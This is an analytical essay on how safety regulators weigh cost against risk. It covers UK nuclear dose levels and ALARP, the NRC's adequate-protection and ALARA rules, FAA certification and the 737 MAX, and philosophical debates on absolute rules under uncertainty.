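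The new off-site level of 0.1 mSv a year does not fit the reasoning behind the old one. ONR still defines the level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which it puts at a yearly death risk of 1 in a million. On the linear model, however, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million. To justify the new level, ONR cites the doses that people might receive around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured, and the law on restricting exposure. These are sensible considerations when deciding where to send inspectors, but they do not bring the risk down to 1 in a million. ONR would do better to say openly that it is prepared to leave a somewhat higher risk alone.

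The difference is small for any one person. If 10,000 neighbours each received the extra 0.08 mSv every year, the model would predict one more death about every 25 years. Only those living closest to a site are likely to receive doses near the new level, so the actual number of deaths should be much lower.

### Objections to the reform

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the government is acting on assumptions. They point out that the Taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with the alternatives. They also accuse the Taskforce of giving no evidence that others could readily check for its claim that ALARP had become too strict, and of paying too little attention to rare but catastrophic accidents.

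Some of these objections are unfair. Anyone can check where the 0.02 mSv figure came from, and the new dose levels for normal operation have little to do with catastrophes. ONR has left its draft levels for the risk of death from accidents at 1 in a million a year. The objection about alternatives is stronger. The Taskforce argued that ministers should consider the benefits of nuclear power when deciding how much risk to tolerate, and estimated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. That estimate assumes the reactor would replace gas. If the country could build wind farms and storage instead, the benefit of accepting more nuclear risk would be smaller. The Taskforce's chapter on ALARP also gives a figure for only one saving, £94m at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, so it shows little about how much the duty adds to the cost of a power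 station.

Other critics think the gross disproportion test already gives operators too much discretion. Sizewell C, now under construction beside Sizewell B, will stand on a platform 7.3 metres above the standard British reference for sea level, about half the height of the one at Hinkley Point C. *Sizewell C* (Scarr, 2026) quotes a statement that raising the platform to 8.8 metres would be "grossly disproportionate", with the cost blacked out. Platform height is only one part of a site's flood defences, so the comparison does not prove that Sizewell C is less safe. But outsiders cannot check a claim of gross disproportion without knowing the cost, while they could check whether a platform met a fixed minimum height.

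The reform was running late by the autumn. The expert panel was due to report in June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings when it published the draft principles in late July. ONR planned to revise its risk framework after receiving the findings, and to issue the final principles by the end of 2026. In early December there was still no sign of the panel's report, the final principles or the promised consultation on the meaning of "grossly disproportionate".

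## How does licensing combine a fixed pass mark with the weighing of costs?

In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor and a federal certificate to sell a new airliner. Both approvals are pass-fail, so a design that misses the required level of safety is rejected, however much the country needs the electricity or airlines need the planes. In principle, cost matters only to improvements beyond that level, as it does at the second step of the air toxics test. Companies and regulators therefore argue mostly about where the pass mark lies and whether a design has reached it.

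### A floor that cost may not lower

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure that a nuclear plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define adequate protection or mention cost. In a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant, federal regulators wrote that how much people need a reactor does not change how safe it is. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 1961, when unions objected to a company building a reactor before anyone had shown that it would be safe to run. The Court let construction continue because the company was risking its own money, and regulators would have to ignore that investment when they decided whether the reactor could operate.

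Plants already running were a harder problem, because engineers keep developing better safety equipment and regulators have to decide when an old plant must install it, a change known as a backfit. Under a 1970 rule, regulators could order a backfit if it gave "substantial, additional protection" that public safety required. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island thought the rule let old plants escape improvement, while others blamed it for indiscriminate orders that had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC added a requirement that the benefits of a backfit justify its costs.

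The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. The NRC replied that it could not excuse a plant from an existing safety standard because of cost, but could consider cost when deciding whether to raise the standard. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. Judge Abner Mikva read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must first decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty", without considering cost at either step. It may then order further improvements, and may use strict cost-benefit analysis for those. Mikva added that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and quoted the Benzene case in support.

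The D.C. Circuit threw out the 1985 rule because the rule blurred this distinction. The 1988 replacement states that costs will not count in "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of the rule. Costs also do not count when the NRC makes a plant comply with existing requirements. Any other backfit must increase safety substantially, and the increase must justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, and the court upheld the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). It did not make the NRC define adequate protection in advance.

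### Which side of the line?

Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run, and a $20m modification would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000. Such an accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem of radiation. Over 20 years, the modification would avoid an expected 1,000 person-rem, worth $5.2m at the NRC's example price of $5,200 per person-rem. If the NRC classes the modification as an improvement, the modification fails the cost test by a factor of almost four, unless the value of the land and property it would save makes up the difference. The owner must install it or shut down if the NRC classes it as necessary for adequate protection.

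The NRC has disregarded cost when requiring one version of a piece of equipment and weighed it when considering others. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered American reactors of a similar type to have reliable vents for relieving pressure before the fuel melts. It classed these vents as necessary for adequate protection, so their cost did not matter. In 2013 it ordered that the vents also work after the fuel has melted, but it treated this as an improvement whose benefits justified the cost. Its staff also wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive material. The benefits the staff could put a dollar value on did not exceed the cost, so they relied on others, such as an extra layer of defence. In 2015 the commission decided not to require filters.

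These classifications may all be defensible, but no published number separates adequate protection from improvement. An official who wants an expensive safeguard has a reason to call it adequate protection, while one who thinks it too expensive can call it an improvement so that it fails the cost test. A court will have trouble detecting such a motive, as with air quality limits.

The backfit rule also makes standards harder to tighten than to loosen. The NRC must justify the cost of a new demand on an existing plant unless the demand is needed for adequate protection or to meet an existing requirement. It doesn't have to justify a voluntary relaxation this way, because the rule covers only new demands.

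### Why the numerical goals are only goals

In 1986 the NRC set numerical goals for how safe nuclear power should be. The risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the first goal came to about 5 in 10 million, and the second came to about 2 in a million.

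A plant does not lose its licence for missing these goals. Engineers estimate its risk by listing the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, then combining the chances of each failure. The estimate depends on rare events such as extreme earthquakes, on how often operators make mistakes, and on whether the engineers have thought of every chain. Two competent teams' estimates can differ by a factor of ten. If the goals were licence conditions, a plant could pass or fail depending on whose estimate the NRC chose.

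The NRC therefore licenses plants mainly against engineering requirements, such as backup cooling systems and the ability to withstand a specified earthquake. It uses the goals to judge whether those requirements are good enough in general, and how far to pursue improvements beyond adequate protection. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but it leaves the public without a binding numerical standard, because plants don't have to meet the goals and nobody has quantified adequate protection.

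### A duty below the dose limit

The NRC sets binding limits on radiation doses during normal operation. A worker may receive up to 5,000 millirem a year and a member of the public up to 100. Even below those limits, licensees must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, recommended in 1959 that doses be "as low as practicable" and later changed the wording to emphasise reasonableness. American regulators introduced the principle in 1971.

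ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, under which avoiding a millirem is worth the same whether a worker is near the limit or far below it. The model therefore gives regulators no reason to stop asking for reductions, but ALARA does, because it requires only reasonable measures.

Suppose a repair would give five workers 200 millirem each, or 1 person-rem in total, and shielding that costs $10,000 would halve the dose. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, so the shielding would cost far more than the $2,600 benefit. Yet plants often spend more than the NRC's figures would justify. The NRC reports that companies' own benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" its own. In the agency's view, ALARA has become an expectation that a company will use any available means of reducing doses, however small the gain. As recently as 2021, the NRC had explained that a company complies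 by taking reasonable steps to track and reduce exposure, and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

The American limit for workers would offer much weaker protection without ALARA. At the NRC's estimate of about 1 fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem, a worker who received the full 5,000 millirem allowed in a year would add 1 in 400 to their lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Forty such years would add about 10 percentage points. The international body recommended an average of no more than 2,000 millirem a year for workers around the time of the NRC's 1991 revision, but the NRC kept its higher limit. Workers rarely receive even a small fraction of that limit, which the NRC attributes to dose management generally based on ALARA.

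### The plan to remove ALARA

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, calling them "flawed". The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. According to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026), the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC drafted its proposal in private. When state radiation officials wrote to comment, the NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), replied that the work would stay private until the agency published a draft.

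The draft came out in July 2026. The NRC kept the linear model and the standard dose limits but proposed deleting every reference to ALARA. A "graded approach" would replace it, with set duties that begin at set doses. The NRC gives these examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do or may do |
|---|---|
| Above 100 millirem | Train the worker in radiation safety |
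| Above 500 millirem | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5,000 millirem | Use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |

Most of these duties already exist. The NRC would also accept cost-benefit analysis to decide on further precautions, so a company could refuse any measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. A company could skip the analysis for public exposure if it expected no member of the public to receive 25 millirem or more a year.

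The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has stressed that the dose limits are not changing. The proposal does keep the standard limits, but it makes them easier to exceed. A worker could receive 10,000 millirem in one year if their five-year total stayed within 25,000, which is no more than the current limit allows over five years. Companies could also apply case by case for a public limit above 100 millirem, without the present ceiling of 500 millirem. A separate constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 10 millirem a year to 25. ASNT (2026) reports that David Garmon of the NRC's staff described the new figure as a reporting threshold and said plants would still have to monitor releases "down to zero".

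### Would doses rise towards the limit?

Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, so that nobody would know whether to drive at 50 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that "reasonable" is too vague. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that dropping ALARA would remove companies' incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*. The speed-limit comparison also supports Lyman's worry, since many drivers travel close to the limit.

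A sudden rise in doses at existing plants seems unlikely because they already have the shielding, procedures and trained staff, and the NRC expects them to change little. New reactors are a bigger concern because their designers have yet to decide how much shielding to install. Nieh calls ALARA a "moving target" for the companies developing them in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A designer who installs less shielding to save money may expose workers to higher doses for decades.

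The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry $9.53m a year, and federal and state regulators almost $1m. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings are "quite small" compared with operating costs and could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses.

At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel the savings. Spread over 100,000 workers, that is 20 millirem each, or about 3 percent of what the average American receives in a year from all sources. The savings the NRC quantified are therefore a weak reason to drop ALARA. Its estimate leaves out benefits it could not quantify, and these could be much larger if the rule does speed up the building of useful reactors.

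A regulator can replace ALARA with cost-benefit analysis and still keep the linear model, because it can accept that a dose carries some risk and decide that avoiding it costs too much. Skipping the analysis below 25 millirem is harder to reconcile with the model, under which small doses to many people can together cause a death. The NRC's best defence is that companies calculate the dose for a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure, so most real neighbours receive far less.

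Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports a graded approach but doubts that the new version is less subjective. She would require individual monitoring starting at 100 millirem a year instead of 500. She also objects to letting workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose, and worries that employers might offer rewards for accepting more radiation.

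The NRC refused requests to extend the comment period, which closed on 31 August 2026. The president's order had called for final rules within 18 months, or by late November. In early December there was still no sign of a final rule on ALARA.

### One failure in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, uses the kind of numerical test that the NRC has kept out of its reactor licences. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour.

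Regulators derived that figure from the accident record. Airliners of the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. To keep new designs at least as safe, regulators allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

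A manufacturer cannot check this by flying the aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Its engineers calculate the risk instead. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which passes. The calculation is invalid if one cause, such as ice, can disable both sensors at once. FAA policy also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

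Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. The guideline is one in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 hours for a "major" failure, which significantly increases the crew's workload or reduces safety margins. An engineer must therefore judge how bad a failure would be before calculating whether it is rare enough, and the severity often depends on how the pilots would respond.

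### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

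Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, not a catastrophic one. It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor driving the stabiliser. A false sensor reading once in 100,000 hours would be just acceptable for a major failure but 10,000 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

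Pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews faced several alarms, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the false reading that could cause it, so the test pilots had not faced the same combination of alarms.

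Congressional investigators later reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, years before the FAA approved the aircraft, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's assumption about pilots had put the failure in a category where the one-in-a-billion test did not apply, although the test itself had not been loosened.

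### A deadline for better alarms

The MAX also lacked the modern alerting system found on Boeing's other current airliners, which ranks alarms by urgency to help pilots decide what to do first. The FAA had updated its alerting standards in 2010, but its rules let the maker of a modified aircraft keep some older standards if meeting the new ones would be impractical. The FAA judges this partly by comparing the cost with the safety gained. Boeing persuaded the FAA that full compliance was impractical for the MAX, so cost helped determine which standards the aircraft had to meet.

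In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying, after 27 December 2022, any new airliner without a modern alerting system. The MAX models already in service could keep flying. Boeing did not win approval for the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, in those two years. It argued that giving these two models a different cockpit from the rest of the family could confuse pilots who flew both. Families of the crash victims and the pilots' union at American Airlines opposed extending the deadline.

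Congress lifted the deadline for the two models in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline had passed. In return, it required two improvements across the MAX family: an additional source of data on the angle of the wing, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and older ones must have them within three years of that certification.

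The bargain may have made the fleet safer than the original deadline would have, because its conditions also apply to MAX aircraft already in service, while the deadline covered only new designs. But any delay in certifying the MAX 10 also delays the improvements to the other MAX aircraft.

The MAX did fail in the ordinary sense in March 2019, when the FAA grounded it. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars. It ended after the company had changed the software to compare two sensors and the FAA had approved new pilot training. When Congress lifted the alerting deadline, it exposed passengers to a risk it had meant to end, but it did so by a public vote, and opponents could demand something in exchange. The assumption about pilots was more dangerous than either of these, because the aircraft had passed on paper and nobody had to ask for an exception or defend the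 extra risk.

An open request for an exemption is easier to stop. In 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 temporarily from safety standards that its engine anti-icing system did not meet. The system could overheat part of the engine housing, and pieces might break off. Boeing wanted to rely on pilots to switch the system off in time while it designed a permanent fix. It withdrew the request in January 2024 under pressure from senators, a few weeks after a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight.

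## Is it coherent to refuse every trade-off when risks are uncertain?

Most of the standards described so far still take cost into account somewhere, through a definition, an exemption or a second stage. This may be simply because officials and legislators gave way to pressure. But some philosophers and legal scholars suspect that refusing every trade-off makes no sense once risks are uncertain. They have a good argument against treating safety as infinitely valuable. The argument is weaker against absolute rules, because some of the best reasons for those rules do not depend on infinite value.

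### Reasons not to weigh

Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for each death avoided. *Pricing the Priceless* (Ackerman and Heinzerling, 2002) argued that no such price is meaningful. Economists often infer it from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work, so £20 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death implies a price of £2m. But a worker who accepts the £20 has not agreed that an employer may kill someone for £2m, and may have had no better job to choose.

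Economists reply, correctly, that any finite safety budget implies a price on life, even if nobody states it. But a price calculated after a decision need not have been the reason for it. Ackerman and Heinzerling also do not treat life as infinitely valuable, since they defend best-available-technology rules, which consider cost without converting deaths into money.

Keating's objection is about who bears the harm. Suppose a factory process saves each of a million customers £20 and kills one neighbour. Under cost-benefit analysis, the process is justified because the total saving of £20m exceeds the £2m assigned to the death. Keating would instead compare the neighbour's death with the £20 that any one customer saves, which is trivial beside a life.

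The argument is weaker when the same people take the risk and get the benefit. If each customer faced a 1-in-a-million risk of death in return for the £20, the official value of that risk would be only £2, and most customers would probably accept. Keating also allows insignificant risks, since people could do very little without imposing some. So the argument puts avoiding serious harm ahead of convenience but does not require zero risk.

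Other defenders of absolute rules distrust the estimates. Suppose a £10m precaution might prevent anything from half a death to 50 deaths. If preventing a death is valued at £2m, the benefit is between £1m and £100m. An official cannot tell from that range whether the precaution is worth its cost, and a company that holds most of the data can argue for the low end. A fixed limit removes the argument about cost but still requires an estimate of exposure, which a company can also bias. A ban on a named ingredient is harder to manipulate because, once it is in force, an inspector only has to check for the ingredient.

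The commitment argument favors ruling out trade-offs in advance, because pressure to accept a risk tends to be greatest after someone has spent money on it, as with the largely built Tellico Dam. By then people can see the benefit and who will receive it, but they may not know who will be harmed. If an official weighs each case afresh, an applicant can make the same request every year and needs to win only once. If the legislature forbids the weighing before any particular company has much at stake, the official has no power to give in. Companies that expect a refusal will also stop designing products that depend on approval.

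This works only if the rule is hard to change. Congress blocked the ban on saccharin after consumers protested, which gave makers of other popular products a reason to lobby legislators instead of the FDA.

### Zero, substitutes and money

Critics object that nobody can eliminate risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general principle of avoiding serious risks forbids every option, because each one carries such risks. For example, keeping nitrite in cured meat may cause cancer, but removing it makes botulism more likely.

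Defenders of absolute rules can reply that the ones in actual law forbid particular acts. A company can always comply with a ban on a dye by leaving the dye out. This avoids the contradiction, but defenders still have to explain why the law should treat a cancer caused by a preservative as worse than the fatal food poisoning the preservative would have prevented.

A ban can also move risk elsewhere, as Judge Williams warned about cosmetic dyes. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener collected examples in *Risk versus Risk* (1995) and pointed out that the new risk may be of a different kind or fall on different people. In 2005 the FAA declined to require separate safety seats for infants on airliners, because it expected the cost of an extra ticket to make some families drive, which is more dangerous.

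One reply to the problem of harmful substitutes is to apply a general safety test to them as well. Another comes from the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, who argued in 2002 that analysts look harder for a regulation's harmful side effects than for its helpful ones. For example, a ban on one pollutant may also reduce others. Substitution therefore does not always defeat the purpose of a ban, but a legislature that never considers substitutes could easily make people less safe.

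Sunstein's other main objection is that money spent on one risk can't be spent on others. In the filter example at the start, a ban cost an extra £170m to prevent one more death. The same money could have prevented 85 deaths elsewhere.

A defender of the ban can answer that nobody would have spent the money that way. A company that escapes a ban keeps the money or lowers its prices, and the regulator cannot redirect it to hospitals. This is a good reply to the claim that the ban sacrifices 85 lives, but a poor one for a railway or health service with a fixed safety budget, where one precaution displaces another. Even when companies pay, the cost falls on customers, workers or shareholders, and a large enough loss of income can damage people's health.

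### Is feasibility a good compromise?

Driesen defends the feasibility standard as a fair way to distribute losses. Cancer devastates the person who gets it, while the cost of preventing it is usually small for each customer or shareholder. He therefore argues that the law should keep requiring reductions until the costs become concentrated too, which happens when many plants close and their workers lose their jobs.

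Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, replied in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that this stopping point has no good justification and produces both too much regulation and too little. Under the benzene limit, for example, an industry that could afford it might have to spend $164m per death avoided. Regulation can also be too lax. Suppose that a £5m precaution would prevent five deaths in an industry that can't afford it. Cost-benefit analysis would require the precaution, because preventing those deaths is valued at £10m, but a feasibility standard would leave the workers at risk. Masur and Posner would count job losses as one more cost instead of letting them set the limit.

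Driesen answered in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) that avoiding widespread closures is a reasonable aim and that cost-benefit analysis is less reliable than its supporters suggest, because agencies often cannot quantify important benefits. A feasibility standard has an advantage here because, after finding a significant risk, a regulator needs to know what the technology costs and what the industry can afford, but not exactly how many people each further reduction will save.

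Masur and Posner's example of the weak industry is still difficult for Driesen. If concentrated harm to individuals matters most, workers facing a high risk of death have a strong claim to protection, even when that protection threatens their jobs. The feasibility standard is easier to defend as a practical rule for regulators with poor data than as an account of what workers deserve.

### When any chance of harm decides everything

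In philosophy, one consideration has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can outweigh the first. Many philosophers refuse some trade-offs, though few now refuse all of them. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, uses "moderate absolutism" for the view that, for example, we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a minor headache.

One way to express the priority of life is to give a death an infinite negative value, but this causes trouble when the death is only possible. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a tiny risk of death counts as much as a certain one. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes a doctor choosing between three cures whose chances of killing the patient are 20 percent, 1 percent and 1 in 100 million. The third is obviously best, but the calculation ranks them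 equally.

That problem goes away if we rank options by their risk of death first and use everything else only to break ties. The doctor then chooses the third cure. But exact ties almost never happen, so lesser goods would almost never affect the choice. Someone who followed this rule could not drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because the drive might kill someone and the headache will not.

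Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolutist has only three ways to deal with such cases:

- Treat any non-zero probability of the forbidden harm as decisive, which rules out almost everything people do.
- Apply the prohibition only when the harm is certain, in which case it almost never applies.
- Choose a threshold, forbid anything riskier whatever the benefit, and allow weighing below it.

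Some absolutists try to avoid this problem by forbidding only intended harm, because people usually know what they intend. Huemer replies that they still have to say how probable a person's innocence must be for intentionally harming them to be forbidden. The distinction would also help little in safety law, because food companies do not intend to cause cancer.

The Delaney Clause avoids the first two options because it bans an additive only after officials have found that it causes cancer. An additive can be lawful even if there is some chance that it is an undiscovered carcinogen. In effect, the clause sets a threshold for the evidence but not for the size of the risk.

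Any threshold needs a justification. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) derives a threshold from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of moral value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose someone would rather watch a game but may have promised to help a friend. If keeping promises is an absolute duty, the principle requires them to help once the chance that they promised reaches 50 percent. Tarsney treats this threshold as the least caution an absolutist must accept, and concedes that it would be far too lenient for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. It would also be too lenient for food safety.

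### Two acts at 4 percent

Thresholds also create a paradox. Suppose a rule forbids any act with more than a 5 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and two acts each carry an independent 4 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84 percent. The rule allows each act whether or not the agent performs the other, but forbids performing both.

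Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but never someone unaware of the danger, and cannot be sure which each skier is. If each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, the 5 percent rule permits either shot but not both. Jackson and Smith add that the marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange if shooting both were permitted with two bullets but not with one.

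The same thing can happen when a regulator approves additives one at a time. Suppose the regulator may approve an additive only if its chance of causing cancer is below 5 percent, and every additive submitted has an independent 4 percent chance. Each one passes, but after 17 approvals the chance that at least one approved additive causes cancer is just over 50 percent.

Tarsney would judge each choice separately, even if one movement carries out several. On this view, the regulator did nothing wrong in approving 17 additives. The marksman may also use a single bullet, but only if shooting each skier separately was possible. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, shooting both is a single choice with a 7.84 percent risk, which the rule forbids. By the same reasoning, a company could sell two additives that each pass separately, but not an inseparable blend of the two, even if customers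 would eat the same amounts. Tarsney accepts that this is counterintuitive.

Tarsney also shows how difficult it is to permit small risks of killing without permitting certain killing. Suppose a person may take a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten people. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so independently, and one person may do so a thousand times. That person will almost certainly kill someone, and should expect to kill ten people while saving 10,000. It seems to make little difference if one button carries out all thousand acts, or if exactly ten people are certain to die instead of ten on average. An absolutist who permits the first act has to explain at which later step the killing becomes wrong.

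### Budgets and limits for additives

The obvious fix is a risk budget, which applies the limit to a whole set of acts. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible in a large society. Even if courts were so cautious that each conviction carried only a 1 in 20,000 chance that the defendant was innocent, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5 percent after about 1,000 convictions.

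A budget is less absurd for additives, because a country can have fewer of them. Suppose a regulator caps the total lifetime cancer risk from additives at 1 in 100,000, and each additive adds a risk of 1 in a million. Ten additives use up the budget. The regulator must then either remove one or refuse an eleventh, even if the eleventh is more useful than any of the first ten. Choosing fairly which one to remove would mean comparing their benefits, which the budget was supposed to avoid. If the regulator always refuses the newcomer, it protects established products, as the FDA did with DES.

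Giving each agent a separate risk budget creates other oddities. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at 95 percent confidence, while another needs 99 percent because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent. If each food company had its own budget, a new firm could sell a dye that an older firm could not, and a large firm could increase its total budget by splitting into subsidiaries, though neither would make shoppers safer.

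*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by basing the prohibition on what each individual may object to. A skier can object to a risk to their own life but not to the combined risk to both skiers. Neither skier has more than a 4 percent chance of being an innocent victim, so the marksman may shoot both.

This answer works well for the skiers but less well for additives, because the same person may eat all of them. A shopper who eats two additives, each with a 4 percent chance of being a carcinogen, has a 7.84 percent chance of eating at least one carcinogen and can reasonably object to that total. A regulator who applied the defence consistently would have to add up each person's exposure, as Congress partly required for pesticides in 1996.

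A limit per person also ignores how many people are at risk. Huemer imagines a soldier who could end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random and killing a million innocent people. A 10 percent limit per person would forbid shooting the man but allow destroying the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 percent. Similarly, a limit of 1 in a million allows a dye that a whole country eats if its risk is just below the limit, but excludes an additive with a risk of 1 in 900,000 that only 1,000 people would ever eat, even though the additive would probably harm nobody.

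### Can anyone ignore a tiny risk consistently?

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that absolutists can give sensible advice about risk by using neglected tools from decision theory. One is a threshold below which a person may ignore a risk, much like the de minimis exception the FDA claimed for dyes.

Smith shows that what such a threshold permits depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and a person may ignore any risk below 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, and the person may ignore all ten.

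A food company could exploit a risk limit that applies to each additive separately. Suppose the limit is a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million and a dye carries a risk of 1 in 200,000. The company replaces it with ten similar dyes that each carry a risk of 1 in 2 million. Every dye now passes, but a person who eats all ten faces the same total risk as before.

Smith's solution is to ignore only abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short trip with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not, however finely the pile is divided.

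This idea fits the Delaney Clause surprisingly well. A cancer caused by a known carcinogen might need no special explanation, however improbable it was, while a cancer caused by an additive that had passed every test would need one. But the idea shares the clause's main weakness, because it could forbid a known risk of 1 in 19 billion while allowing a much larger chance of an unexpected harm.

Huemer would give up infinite weight. If the certainty of killing an innocent person counts heavily against an act, a 1 percent chance of doing so should count a hundredth as much. Two 4 percent risks then count twice as much as one, whether we assess them together or separately. Life can still have enormous weight, much as safety does under the British gross disproportion test.

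### Absolute values and absolute rules

Someone can believe that a value is absolute without believing that the law protecting it should be, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two claims.

Suppose a legislator believes that no amount of money can justify a death. A ban on a preservative would prevent 10 cancers but cause 20 deaths from food poisoning. The legislator has good reason to vote against the ban, because it would cause more deaths than it would prevent. Holding an absolute value therefore does not generally support absolute rules, and it can be a reason to reject a rule that considers only one kind of harm.

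Someone can also coherently support a ban while accepting trade-offs in principle. Flemming argued for the colour ban because no one knew what dose was safe, so he did not need to claim that preventing cancer outweighed every other concern.

The commitment argument can likewise start from ordinary costs and benefits. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications. Ninety of the products would each bring a net benefit of £1m, and the other ten would each do £30m of net harm. A perfect regulator would approve only the 90, for a gain of £90m. A regulator under pressure would also approve half of the harmful products, which would do £150m of harm and leave society £60m worse off overall. A complete ban would produce no gain or loss, so it is the better rule for the regulator under pressure, even though it wrongly blocks 90 of the 100 products.

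Huemer's paradox does not affect this argument, because it does not give infinite weight to anything. The argument does depend on the figures, though. If each harmful product did only £10m of damage, the same fallible regulator would leave society £40m better off, and the ban would be a mistake.

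## Have strict standards protected people better in practice?

A ban protects people better than a fallible regulator only if regulators approve harmful products often enough, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Legislatures tend to write their strictest rules for hazards that frighten people, such as carcinogens, so a comparison of strict and flexible laws is also a comparison of different hazards. Researchers have come closest to separating the effect of the law from the effect of the hazard by modelling several rules for the same pesticides, and by studying one agency's decisions before and after a court restricted how it could consider costs.

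### Zero risk in some foods, or low risk in all

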